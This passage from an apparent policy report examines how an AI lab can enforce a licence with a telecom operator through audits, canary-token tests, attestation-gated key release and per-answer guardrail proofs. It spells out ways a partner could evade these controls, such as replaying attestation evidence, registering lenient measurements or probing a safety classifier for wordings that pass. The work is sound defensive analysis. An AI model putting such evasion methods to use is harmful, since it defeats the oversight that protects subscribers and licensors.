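Suppose that the telecom operator could earn $2 million a year by reselling access, that the sanction is $10 million, and that an audit detects resale 60% of the time. If the lab audits one year in four, the expected sanction is 0.25 × 0.6 × $10 million, or $1.5 million a year, so the operator still gains an expected $500,000 a year by reselling. With an audit every year, the expected sanction rises to $6 million and resale is no longer profitable. The break-even point is an audit one year in three, when the expected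 sanction equals the $2 million earned from resale.

The lab could also raise the sanction. With audits one year in four, any sanction above $13.3 million would be enough in theory. This looks cheaper than sending auditors, but a court may not enforce a very large penalty, and a liability cap may reduce what the operator pays. More frequent audits don't have these drawbacks.

These figures assume that the operator cares only about money and weighs a possible loss by its expected value. Most companies have other reasons to keep a promise. A phone company would worry about its reputation and its regulator, so auditing it less often than one year in three might be enough. A government partner may care much less about the sanction, since taxpayers would pay it rather than the officials who wanted the forbidden use.

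The formula also treats the operator as one person who weighs the whole deal. But a sales manager might resell access to earn a bonus, while the company would pay the sanction. An analyst who tracks a former partner gains nothing for the company. The prospect of a sanction can still help in such cases, but only indirectly, by giving the operator a reason to supervise its staff.

The calculation also assumes that the operator can't predict which year the auditor will come. If the lab audits every fourth year and each audit covers only the current year, the operator can resell for three years and stop for the fourth.

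Keeping records longer makes it harder to get away with resale. Suppose the operator resells for only one year, but the evidence survives for two more and an audit in any of the three years is equally likely to find it. If the chance that an audit takes place and finds the resale is 15% each year, the chance of escaping all three years is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 61%. The operator therefore has a 39% chance of losing $10 million, an expected cost of $3.9 million, so auditing one year in four is enough to deter resale after all. The telecom licence's one-year retention period gives up most of this advantage. If resale continues year after year, keeping records longer helps less unless the sanction grows with each year of breach.

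The lab also has to use its audit right. An operator that has never been audited will assume an audit is unlikely, whatever the contract allows. The lab's sales team may not want to audit a customer that pays $10 million a year, and the lab would normally pay for an audit that found no breach. Committing in the licence to a minimum number of audits would make the threat more credible.

The same condition is much harder to meet for tracking. If unlawful tracking were worth $2 million a year to the operator, even a yearly audit would have to detect it at least 20% of the time. The actual detection rate could easily be lower, because prompts are missing and court orders are under seal.

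### When the partner chooses the auditor

The 60% in the example is the chance that the lab learns about resale, so it depends on the auditor's honesty as well as its skill. An auditor that hopes for repeat business has a reason to please whoever hires it. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to commission environmental audits from auditors they chose and paid themselves.

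*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment with 473 plants in Gujarat, India. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new audit system and left the rest under the old one, in which each plant picked its own auditor. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff revisited some of the plants and repeated the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

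Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants' emissions also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the heaviest polluters cut theirs. The drop in emissions matters most for a licensor, because it shows that honest reports changed the audited companies' behaviour as well as the paperwork.

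The experiment by Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so a licensor can't tell exactly how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements. It would be risky to copy only one and expect the same effect.

Almost the same conflict of interest arises here. If the telecom operator hires the auditor and can replace it next year, the auditor loses a client by reporting resale. If such an auditor doesn't report half of the resale it discovers, the lab's chance of learning about resale falls from 60% to 30%. To break even, the lab must then order an audit in two years out of three instead of one.

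Repeat checks are harder to transfer from pollution inspections to model audits. A factory that polluted on Monday is often still polluting on Thursday, so a second team can measure the same chimney. A second auditor of the telecom operator would see only the surviving records, so if staff had deleted the relevant prompts before the first visit, both auditors would miss them. Pollution inspectors can also compare a reading with a legal limit, whereas an auditor may have to judge whether an outside contractor was doing the operator's own work or buying access under another name, and two honest auditors could disagree about that.

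If the lab chose and paid the auditor, the auditor would lose its incentive to protect the operator, but it might read doubtful cases in the lab's favour because the lab would benefit from any sanction. Under an arrangement closer to the Gujarat reform, both companies would agree on a list of firms in advance, a third party would draw one at random for each audit, and the firm would receive a fixed fee from an account that both companies fund. A second firm could recheck a sample of the findings. Concern for their reputation may help keep large accounting firms honest, but it is weak protection when audit reports are confidential and outsiders never learn which ones were wrong.

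### Breaches that surface without an audit

**Microsoft and the Israeli military.** On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls from broad surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit this use. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consultancy. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit within Israel's Ministry of Defense. Microsoft continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel, according to GeekWire.

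Microsoft had already reviewed the ministry's use of its technology and said in May that it had found no breach of its terms. In the same statement, it acknowledged that it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers, and that it had no view of the ministry's work on other companies' clouds. Smith explained that privacy commitments also kept the company from reading the customer's content in its autumn review, so it relied on its own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages. Those records supported parts of The Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get.

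The telecom lab would be in a weaker position than Microsoft, which at least had records of how much storage its customer used. If a partner runs the model in its own building and pays a flat fee, the licensor has no such records. Charging by usage would create them, since the partner would have to report its volume and the auditor could check that figure against the machines. A sudden rise in volume might indicate resale but not tracking, which needs only a few requests.

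Press reports are too irregular for a licensor to depend on. Someone has to know about the misuse, object to it and find a journalist, and the story has to interest the public. A story about the resale of telecom software probably wouldn't. The lab could improve its chances of learning about misuse by requiring the operator to let employees report suspicions directly to the lab without punishment.

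**Covert tests of inference providers.** An outsider can sometimes test a provider's promise about data by planting bait in prompts and watching for it to reappear. Many inference providers, companies that run AI models for others, offer zero data retention, a promise not to routinely store prompts and answers after processing. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, describes how the security company Dragos tested such providers by placing bait called canary tokens in two million prompts. Dragos found three breaches, theft of prompts, and disregard for customers' retention settings.

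A canary token is a piece of information that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. From July to November 2026, Dragos put unique web links and login keys to empty cloud accounts in each test prompt (Constantin, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, 2026). When someone tried a key, Dragos could tell which prompt it came from and which provider had handled that prompt. In late October, attackers stole every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods, and they began testing some of the keys within hours.

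Not all of the failures Dragos found show that a provider broke its word about retention. Outside attackers had broken into three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. Some of the stolen requests carried a zero-retention setting, but an intruder can copy a request as it arrives even if the provider never stores it. There was stronger evidence that a Chinese AI lab ignored such settings. According to anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the lab's systems opened the links in about two-thirds of the requests that Dragos had marked for no data collection or zero retention.

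The Chinese developer MiniMax later acknowledged that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in its logs and opened some of them, including links from zero-retention requests. It described this as a security measure and reported no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties. The explanation is plausible, but a customer who had asked for zero retention would still have reason to complain. In a separate case, the software company Notion disclosed that its supplier Fireworks AI had kept data despite a contractual promise of zero retention (Kang 2026, *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*).

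OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many inference providers, acted within days of the Dragos report. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that it had dropped three providers, withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (a provider's access points for particular models) and notified all customers who might be affected. It withdrew some of those labels only as a precaution, without a proven breach. OpenRouter's documentation had presented retention policies as stated in each provider's terms. The company now plans to run tests like Dragos's continuously, and an endpoint must pass validation to regain the label.

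The telecom lab could use a similar method to detect resale. A reseller has to offer access to buyers, so the lab could pose as one, send prepared questions and recognise its own model from the answers. If it had given each partner's copy a slightly different response to a few of those questions, it could also tell which partner the access came from. The operator would get no notice, and the lab would not need to read any subscriber's data.

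Test purchases would change the earlier calculation even if they succeeded only occasionally. If the lab audits one year in four and test purchases independently catch resale one year in ten, the operator escapes detection in 76.5% of years. Its expected sanction rises from $1.5 million to $2.35 million, which is more than it earns from resale.

A test that finds nothing is weaker evidence. Dragos could detect only people who used the bait links or keys, so a provider that only stored prompts would have passed. Likewise, an operator that sells only to two trusted companies would never answer a stranger's enquiry. Test purchases can't detect unlawful tracking at all, because the analyst serves no outside buyers. The lab still needs the location database's access logs or a report from someone inside the company to detect that.

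## How attestation controls the release of decryption keys

The telecom operator's staff could switch on the safety classifier the day before an annual audit, and the auditor would find it running. Attestation checks the software when the model starts. If someone has removed the classifier from the approved software, the decryption key isn't released and the model can't run.

NVIDIA's reference architecture, last updated in June 2026, has two versions that release the key in nearly the same way. One puts the model in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a physical one. The other uses Kubernetes, a common system for managing software across many machines.

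### From signed software to a usable key

The lab first builds an image, a single package of all the software that will run alongside the weights, and signs it so that no one can pass off another package as the lab's. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* limits the image to the program that serves the model, the program that collects evidence and a few supporting parts, with remote login disabled. If remote login were possible, the operator's administrators could start the approved image, pass every check and then change the software from inside.

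The lab then encrypts the weights and writes the key-release policy, which sets the conditions a machine must meet to receive the key. The operator can store the encrypted files on ordinary disks, since a copy taken to another site is unreadable without the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies with one key. If the lab uses a different key for each partner, a key leaked from one partner won't decrypt another's files.

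Next come the reference values for the image, the firmware (low-level software built into the machine) and the state of the AI chips. To produce measurements that can be compared with them, the machine measures each piece of software before starting it and adds the result to a register, a small protected store that software can add to but not overwrite. If *R* is the register's current value and *m* is the measurement of the next piece, the new value is

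*R′* = *H*(*R* ‖ *m*)

where ‖ means joining the two and *H* is a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint. Each value depends on everything that started before it. If the operator loads a tampered driver and then the approved serving program, the final value is still wrong, and there is no practical way to compute a further piece that would correct it. Intel's processors have one register for the firmware and others for the later stages of start-up, according to the cloud provider Verda, and code signed by Intel maintains them.

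In the Kubernetes version of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the platform operator and the company that supplies the confidential-computing software together register the approved measurements. But the telecom operator is the platform operator here, so it could register a version without the classifier. The lab should therefore insist on defining the approved measurements itself, which NVIDIA's division of responsibilities allows.

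When the operator starts the machine, the checking service sends it a nonce, a random number that the service uses only once. The machine must include the nonce in its signed evidence. Otherwise the operator could record the evidence from a start with the approved software and replay it later while running something else.

The processor and the AI chips must both supply evidence, because the weights pass through both. An operator might run the approved image on a protected processor but leave an AI chip in its ordinary mode, where debugging tools could read the weights from the chip's memory. Evidence from the chip would show that it was in the wrong mode.

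The service compares the attestation evidence with the reference values and the policy. It also checks the chip makers' certificates and revocation lists to catch hardware whose signing key or firmware is no longer safe. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* requires the system to fail closed, meaning it withholds the key if anything is missing or doesn't match. The operator therefore can't get a revoked machine accepted by blocking access to the revocation list.

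The last step is to deliver the model's key only to the software that supplied the evidence. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the protected software creates a temporary public and private key pair. It puts the public key in the signed evidence and keeps the private key in protected memory. The service encrypts the model's key with the public key, so only that software can decrypt it. Without this step, the operator could forward evidence from an approved machine and collect the model's key on an unapproved one.

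The software then decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts accepting requests. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* calls attestation "the point where the business agreement becomes enforceable." The system logs each key release without recording prompts or answers. If the lab or a neutral party keeps that log, the lab has a record of every time the software starts, and the operator can't edit it.

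NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires a finished installation to refuse, among other things, an unapproved image, an attached debugger, expired certificates and any change to the launch settings, even in the number of virtual processors. The model must also fail to start if the developer has disabled the key. The appendix gives expected results rather than findings from real sites, so the lab should run the tests at the operator's data centre. It can use a harmless test key before it supplies the real one.

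### The case for not needing the partner's word

NVIDIA's claim for this procedure is that checking evidence and releasing keys "replace direct platform trust". VentureBeat makes a similar claim about cloud providers, which it thinks customers can now verify cryptographically and need not trust by contract. Applied to the safety classifier in the telecom licence, the argument has four premises:

1. The weights are useless without the key.
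2. The key goes only to approved software.
3. The approved software includes the safety classifier and can't answer requests without it.
4. The hardware reports truthfully which software it started.

If all four premises are true, the model never answers a request without the classifier, whatever the operator promised, and the lab doesn't need an audit to check. But the premises have to remain true for as long as the weights are worth protecting, because anyone who obtains the decrypted weights even once can run them on ordinary machines indefinitely, without the classifier or further checks.

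Encrypted weights are useless without the key, because there is no known practical way to break the standard ciphers used to encrypt large files. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief could still store encrypted weights until the key leaks or codebreaking improves. The telecom operator holds an encrypted copy from the first day, so it could do this with little effort, but a model several years old may no longer be worth much.

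An unencrypted copy elsewhere is probably a bigger danger. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an insecure backup, which would defeat the encryption however secure the operator's site was. The operator could also train another model to imitate the licensed one from its answers, without access to the weights.

Whether the key goes only to approved software depends mostly on who controls the service that holds the keys. In NVIDIA's virtual-machine design, the developer uploads its keys and policy to a key service on the customer's premises. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if anyone but the model's owner hosts the service, and only software rules protect it, the host can technically decrypt the weights. An intruder who took over the administrator's account at a cloud provider could do so with "a simple policy edit". The telecom operator's administrators might be able to do the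 same to a server in their building.

One remedy is to keep the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. Whoever sets the module's policy still controls how the keys are used, so the lab would have to control that policy too. Another remedy is to run the key service inside its own trusted execution environment. This is harder to build, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a RAND report on securing model weights effectively requires it for models whose theft would be most dangerous.

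The lab could host the service instead. The operator may object, because its model then couldn't restart if the connection or the lab's servers failed. A neutral key-release authority with servers in two places would reduce that risk without giving the operator the keys. This seems the best compromise for the telecom licence, as long as neither company can change the policy alone.

The lab also has to keep the list of approved software up to date. If researchers find a security hole in an old image, an attacker can deliberately start that image and use the hole to steal the weights. Attestation would still succeed because the image is on the list, so the lab has to remove its reference value. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* recommends preserving old values so that a customer can return to the previous version if an update fails. That is reasonable for ordinary updates,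 but when an update closes a serious hole, the lab should block the old version even if this leaves the operator without a model for a few hours.

Maintenance also makes the operator dependent on the lab. Updating the firmware or some of the host software can change the attestation evidence, and the machine then gets no key until someone approves the new values. An operator that needs to install an urgent security patch would want the lab to promise to review the new values quickly.

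**The approved software includes the safety classifier and can't answer requests without it.** NVIDIA's list of what belongs in the image doesn't include a safety classifier, but the lab can add one. The classifier has to run inside the protected environment, because the operator could bypass one on an ordinary server. The measurements have to cover the classifier's weights and its threshold for blocking requests, or the operator could swap in a classifier that approves everything. The serving program must also withhold its answer if the classifier crashes.

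Attestation can't show that the lab got any of this right. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique, chief platform officer of the confidential-computing company OPAQUE, makes the same point about software that could leak weights: "An attested application with an approved export function still has that function."

Accidental flaws are harder to exclude than badly chosen functions. The operator chooses every prompt and can experiment for months. If it found a bug in how the serving program reads requests, it might be able to run its own code inside the protected environment. The measurements taken at start-up would not reveal this. A small software image reduces the risk because it contains less code to exploit.

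The operator also has reason to distrust the image, because the operator feeds subscribers' data into software that the lab wrote. NVIDIA acknowledges that whoever runs the hardware can't assume a developer's software is harmless. Pattern Labs and Anthropic would let every party inspect the source code, and they want proof that the finished program matches it. For example, the lab and the operator could each build the program from the same source and check that the results are identical. Without such a check, a party that controls the build could add a hidden function.

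NVIDIA thinks the parties can usually agree on signed software, permitted network connections and logging rules without full access to each other's code, and it reserves source review for high-security deployments. The telecom operator should ask for source review, because location data is sensitive enough to justify the effort. If the lab worries that the operator would study the classifier to find ways around it, the lab could encrypt the classifier's weights, like the model's, and disclose only the code that runs them.

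In NVIDIA's Kubernetes version, a confidential-computing software provider supplies the guest image in which the lab's software runs, so the lab also has to trust that provider's code.

**The hardware reports truthfully which software it started.** In NVIDIA's design, the lab has to trust AMD or Intel for the processor and NVIDIA for the AI chip. These companies have to keep their signing keys secret and design chips that measure software correctly. They have strong commercial reasons to do both, but mistakes are possible. Pogorelec points out that checking a signature can't reveal that an attacker has extracted the key from the chip. Researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential-computing chips, and a partner has the machine in its own building. Against a skilled and determined partner, this is probably the weakest of the four premises.

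The lab therefore still has to trust several parties, but they have less reason to cheat than the operator does. NVIDIA would endanger its business with every AI developer if it helped a telecom operator forge evidence. A government partner, however, may have legal power over a chip maker or a key-release authority. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are American companies, so attestation gives the lab less assurance against the Pentagon than against a telecom operator.

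### The Weight Custody Manifest

Under NVIDIA's architecture, the parties decide how to record the conditions they have agreed. The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard that OPAQUE released in September 2026, is one proposed way to do this. Siddique told Pogorelec that "WCM protects the model from the customer," whereas existing confidential AI protects the customer from the model.

A manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and lists the hardware evidence a machine must provide and the accepted measurements of the serving software. The model's builder and its custodian, who runs the key-release service, both sign the file. In the telecom licence, the lab would be the builder and the key-release authority would be the custodian.

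Because both parties must sign the manifest, neither can add an accepted measurement without the other noticing. A dishonest custodian could still ignore the manifest and hand over the key, so the lab has to choose a custodian it trusts.

The key service also needs its own record of which manifest applies. If it accepted any correctly signed file, the operator could create two signing keys, write a lenient manifest and sign it in both roles. In Siddique's example, the identity of the approved manifest is fixed at the key service beforehand to prevent this. The rest of the procedure is much like NVIDIA's. It uses a single-use challenge, evidence from the processor (and from the AI chip where the policy requires it), and a key encrypted for the software that gave the evidence.

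The manifest also makes permission renewable, as in a key lease, and the protected software must wipe the key from memory if its permission lapses. This needs a clock that the partner can't turn back. Siddique adds that a program's "expired" status doesn't by itself show that the key has been wiped from memory.

Siddique tested the release decision with OPAQUE's software kit, using the same manifest throughout. The key service released a key when it received the approved measurement. It then refused a measurement that stood for a modified serving program, because that value wasn't on the accepted list. The lab needs this behaviour if the operator removes the classifier. But the software had made up the evidence for the test, the key was a placeholder and there were no model weights. The test shows that the program looks up a value in a list correctly, but not whether a real chip would report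 the modified program.

OPAQUE also published 91 test cases, all of which the reference software passes. They cover the signatures on the manifest, the decision to release the key, what the software does with the key afterwards, and models derived from the original. According to Pogorelec, 69 of the 91 belong to the first two of four levels. The tests again use invented certificates for the processor evidence, and they skip the cryptographic check of AI chips. Other companies that write their own version can use the tests to check that it behaves in the same way. Siddique describes the run as a self-test, not an independent certification.

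OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 chip and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. These runs are stronger evidence than the public tests because real chips produced the attestation evidence, but the company reporting them is also promoting the standard. Successful key release on hardware that no one is attacking is also weak evidence that the exchange would withstand a partner who tampers with the hardware in its own data centre.

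The company also reports that two independent builds of its software kit matched across 5,948 files. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend this kind of comparison. It makes a hidden change during the build less likely, but any flaw in the source code would appear in both builds.

The specification has not reached version 1.0. For now, a licensor could use the manifest to record approved software, but it should test key release on the partner's machines before relying on it.

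### Products and deployments

The components are commercially available. In October 2025, the data-security company Fortanix announced an on-premises platform with NVIDIA. Fortanix (2025) claims that the platform checks the attestation evidence before releasing keys through a hardware security module. The virtual-machine version of NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* uses Fortanix's products for both attestation and key storage. In that version, the model's developer controls the key policy and the customer controls the infrastructure.

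NVIDIA reports validating this setup on Dell servers with eight RTX PRO 6000 chips, each with about 96 GB of memory. The Kubernetes version of NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* supports only one chip of this type per protected machine. At one byte per parameter, 96 GB can hold a model with fewer than 96 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. In 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimated that the largest models had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. A licensor of such a model would need hardware that can combine several chips in one protected machine. NVIDIA supports this for the B200 and some of its other chips.

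NVIDIA describes the open-source Kubernetes version, which became generally available in May 2026, as validated for production use in regulated industries. Red Hat's version still offers its confidential features for AI chips only as a technology preview. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* notes that the open-source release doesn't cover connecting an external key-management system or keeping the key service running when a server fails. Because these determine who holds the keys and whether the model can restart, the lab and the operator would have to test them separately.

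Running the model under protection should slow it only slightly. NVIDIA claims up to 98% of the performance of an unprotected system, but that is the best case.

Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that NVIDIA added Confidential Bare Metal in October 2026. This option lets frontier developers use dedicated servers belonging to cloud companies or other businesses. NVIDIA says the developer operates and verifies these machines itself. A licensor might prefer this, but a partner that wants to run the model with its own staff would have to give up much of its control.

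Deepgram's and SpaceXAI's deployments most resemble the telecom licence among those NVIDIA lists. NVIDIA's short descriptions of them mention only keeping weights and data secret, so they are no evidence that either company makes key release depend on a safety classifier. Apple's plan to use NVIDIA chips for Private Cloud Compute is less relevant because Apple would be running AI features for its own users.

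## Which licence terms attestation can enforce

With key release in place, the telecom operator can't run the model without the safety classifier. Whether the lab can enforce the other licence terms this way depends on where a breach happens. If the breach changes a measurement, the machine gets no key. If it happens while the model is running, the approved software can refuse the request, provided it can recognise the breach from information the operator can't falsify. If a request looks suspicious but doesn't clearly break a rule, the software can only log it. Attestation can't stop an employee from emailing an answer to a friend, because that changes nothing inside the protected environment.

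*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that software in a trusted execution environment can give evidence of how someone used the hardware, but can't stop them from using it in forbidden ways. The telecom operator can run any other model on the same chips. The lab can only keep its own weights unreadable, by withholding the decryption key.

The mechanisms also differ in maturity. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of governing AI models in use as "currently deployable", "near-term" (two to three years away), "requires R&D" (five to ten years) or "speculative". A mechanism counts as currently deployable once a major provider uses the underlying technology in production, even if a determined opponent could defeat it. The table shows the paper's rating for the mechanism closest to each licence term.

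| Licence term | Effect of attestation and key release | Ansari's rating | Contract clause for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved software | Block other software | Near-term | No attempts to get around the checks |
| Safety classifier switched on | Block, if the measurements cover the classifier | Deployable; proof for each answer requires R&D | No disguising of requests |
| No modification of the model | Block changes to the weights | Near-term | No imitation models; limits on standing instructions |
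| Approved hardware | Block unlisted chips | Near-term | Notice before replacing or moving machines |
| Location | Record indirect signs only | Deployable, for routing only | Named site and a right to visit |
| Volume limits | Block, if the count is reliable | Deployable | Price and procedure for extra use |
| Eligible users | Block callers without an account | Deployable | Definition of a user; no resale |
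| Forbidden purposes | Block or record suspicious requests | Deployable, as filtering | Acceptable-use policy and audit right |
| Later use of outputs | None | Not rated | Limits on disclosure and reuse |
| Incident reporting | Record some technical failures | Not rated | Duty to notify by a deadline |
| Keeping usage records | Ensure that the software writes them | Deployable on a provider's own servers | Retention period; no deletion |

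### Software, hardware and location

Attestation works best for enforcing the operator's duty to run approved software with the classifier on, which applies even in an emergency. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* allows the operator to restart or replace a failed system, but requires approval for a repair that changes a measured component, as it does for any other update.

An operator that fails the check loses nothing and can try again, but the contract can make any attempt to circumvent the check a breach. Even the template that Bridge and colleagues drafted for customers forbids attempts to circumvent the supplier's security, access or usage-monitoring controls. The log of key releases would record each refusal and the reason for it. A single refusal is weak evidence of circumvention, because an expired certificate or a routine firmware update can also cause one.

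A ban on modifying the model is nearly as easy to enforce. The operator can't retrain weights that it can't read, and the approved software doesn't need a training function. But the operator can still change the model's behaviour by putting standing instructions in front of every request. The lab could include its own instructions in the measured settings. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* describes a similar approach, in which any change to the service's configuration changes the measurements. Instructions that arrive with a request are ordinary input, though, so the licence needs to define which of them count as modification.

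The operator could also train a second model on the licensed model's answers without changing any measurement. The template by Bridge and colleagues covers this by banning systematic querying meant to replicate the model.

The lab can approve individual chips rather than a type of chip. NVIDIA (2026) explains in its product terms for confidential computing that each AI chip has certificates that uniquely identify it. The key-release authority could therefore accept only listed chips, which would enforce the usual contractual limit to "designated systems". Chips fail, so the operator would have to report each replacement and wait for the list to be updated.

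A chip's identity doesn't reveal where it is, because the certificates that prove it travel with the machine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a companion taxonomy to Ansari's, cites a proposal to base location checks on the trusted execution environment of NVIDIA's H100 chip, but licensors can't buy this yet. NVIDIA's attestation service may collect the IP address of a machine that contacts it, but that address shows where the traffic joins the internet, which may be far from the chip. Ansari finds the same weakness in cloud providers' location features, which record where a request enters the system and where the provider routes it but don't measure where the chip is.

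An ordinary site visit works better than cryptography here. The operator can change a software setting in a minute, but it can't easily bring a rack of servers back from another country before the auditor arrives. The auditor only has to find the machines and compare their identities with the list.

### Users, purposes and records

The approved software can count requests and stop when the operator reaches a monthly limit. The count has to survive a restart, but the operator controls the disks, so it is safer for the key-release authority to keep the total. A limit close to the operator's own needs would leave little capacity to resell. The contract would then need a quick way to raise the limit, or an honest operator could lose access to the model in a busy month.

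Controls on users offer only partial protection. The software can reject any request that doesn't come from a registered account, which keeps out an outside company that tries to connect directly. But the operator decides who gets an account, and an employee with an account can pass answers to an outsider or run a program that forwards the outsider's questions. The lab could issue the accounts itself after checking each person's employment. This would make casual resale harder and give the lab a list of names for an auditor, but it wouldn't reveal where an answer went.

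For the ban on tracking, take the analyst who gives the model a subscriber's phone-mast records and asks for the subscriber's movements. A well-trained classifier could recognise this as a tracking request, but it can't know whether a court order exists. The lab could respond in several ways:

- The software could block every request of this kind. That would also stop the lawful ones, which may be why the operator wanted the model.
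- The software could answer and flag the request for the auditor. The subscriber has then already lost their privacy, but the lab has a short list to check.
- The software could refuse to answer until the analyst enters a court order number. Attestation would guarantee that somebody typed a number, though not that it is genuine.

The last option becomes much stronger if courts digitally sign their orders in a machine-readable form. The approved software could then verify the signature and check that the order names the same subscriber, without showing the order to the lab. This would turn part of a use term into a configuration term. An analyst could still remove the phone number and describe the data as a delivery van's movements, so the lab would also need its audit right.

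Only the contract can restrict how outputs are used later. Suppose the analyst has a valid court order, gets a lawful answer and sells it to a debt collector a week later. Every technical check would still have passed. Suppliers know how hard such limits are to enforce. Bridge and colleagues propose letting customers build their own internal AI tools as long as they don't sell competing ones, but warn that the supplier may resist because the exception is difficult to police.

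Attestation helps only slightly more with incident reporting. The key-release log automatically records a failed check or changed firmware, but not an employee's misuse. Reporting also depends on how the licence defines an incident. The definition in the template by Bridge and colleagues includes unauthorised access to model weights and attempts to extract the model. An analyst who uses a valid account to track a neighbour is not attacking the model, so the telecom licence should name that kind of misuse separately.

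Attestation can ensure that the approved software writes usage records, but not that the operator keeps them for a year. In NVIDIA's design, the model's developer controls which events the software emits, and the platform operator controls whether anyone collects them.

The lab can still make deletion detectable. If each record contains a fingerprint of the one before it, removing a record breaks the chain. The software could send the latest fingerprint to the key-release authority each day, so that the operator couldn't rebuild the chain undetected. Ansari cites a research system called Omega that has a tamper-evident log. The lab couldn't recover the missing prompts from a broken chain, but the contract could treat the break itself as a breach, so the lab wouldn't have to prove what the prompts contained.

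### Proof that the classifier ran

The attestation evidence described so far covers a machine's state at startup. It doesn't show that a particular answer passed through the classifier. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that gives evidence of this for each answer. Their system is meant for a different customer, someone who chats with another company's AI agent (a program that plans and uses tools on its own) and can't tell whether the company runs the safety checks it advertises. They call any such check a guardrail, including a safety classifier.

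The guardrail is open source and sits in a wrapper program inside a trusted execution environment. The hardware measures the wrapper first. The wrapper then loads the company's private agent and passes everything the agent receives and produces through the guardrail. For each answer, the hardware signs a document that contains the wrapper's measurement and a second fingerprint,

*d* = *H*(*x*, *r*)

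where *x* is the user's question and *r* is the answer. The user can calculate the expected measurement from the public source code, recalculate *d* and check the signature. If the company has removed the guardrail, the measurement is wrong. If it has edited the answer afterwards, *d* is wrong.

Jin and colleagues tested this with an agent called OpenClaw on an Amazon server. Verification caught all ten attempts in which they changed a line of the guardrail's code, all 100 in which they altered the signed document, and all 100 in which they altered the answer. These results are good evidence that they implemented the cryptography correctly, but no evidence of how the system would fare against a skilled attacker, because nobody attacked the hardware or looked for vulnerabilities in the wrapper.

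The protection made the guardrails and the agent's answers 25% to 38% slower. Producing the signed document took about 100 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a typical unprotected one that could run the agent, mainly because the whole protected program has to fit in memory. The slowdown and the server cost are weak evidence about the telecom licence, because a large model needs an expensive machine anyway and part of the delay came from routing traffic in and out of the protected environment.

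In the experiments, the language model and the guardrails' models ran on outside companies' servers. The signed document therefore proved that the approved program had called the safety classifier, but the user had to trust the outside service to run the classifier properly. The telecom lab would avoid this reliance on an outside service by keeping both models inside the protected environment.

A licensor would also want to change the version the researchers demonstrated on the messaging app Telegram, because its fingerprint covered the answer but not the question, which matters at least as much to an auditor investigating tracking.

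Jin and colleagues warn against treating proof of a guardrail as proof of safety, and their measurements show why. The content classifier, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in a test set of chatbot conversations and wrongly flagged 11% of the safe ones. If the telecom operator's classifier were equally accurate on the earlier example of 100,000 prompts, 50 of them unlawful tracking requests, it would catch 27 of the 50 and flag about 11,000 innocent prompts. An auditor would do better to ignore the flags and search the 5,000 prompts about a subscriber's location. A classifier trained for this one task should be far more accurate, but when misuse is this rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces many more false alarms than real cases.

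The guardrail has to be open source for the user to check it, so a dishonest company can study it and practise getting past it. The telecom lab could keep its classifier's weights secret, but the operator could still learn by trial and error which wordings get through. Jin and colleagues also note that the measurement does not cover the private agent. If the agent can run its own code inside the protected environment, it might bypass the guardrail, so they suggest limiting what a company loads later to text instructions. The same precaution would suit a partner that wants to add its own tools to a licensed model.

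### Partners that don't cooperate

The ratings in the table are too optimistic for a licensor to rely on. Ansari bases them on the hosted services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, where the provider runs the filter, counts the requests and closes the accounts. A partner that runs the model in its own data centre does all of this itself.

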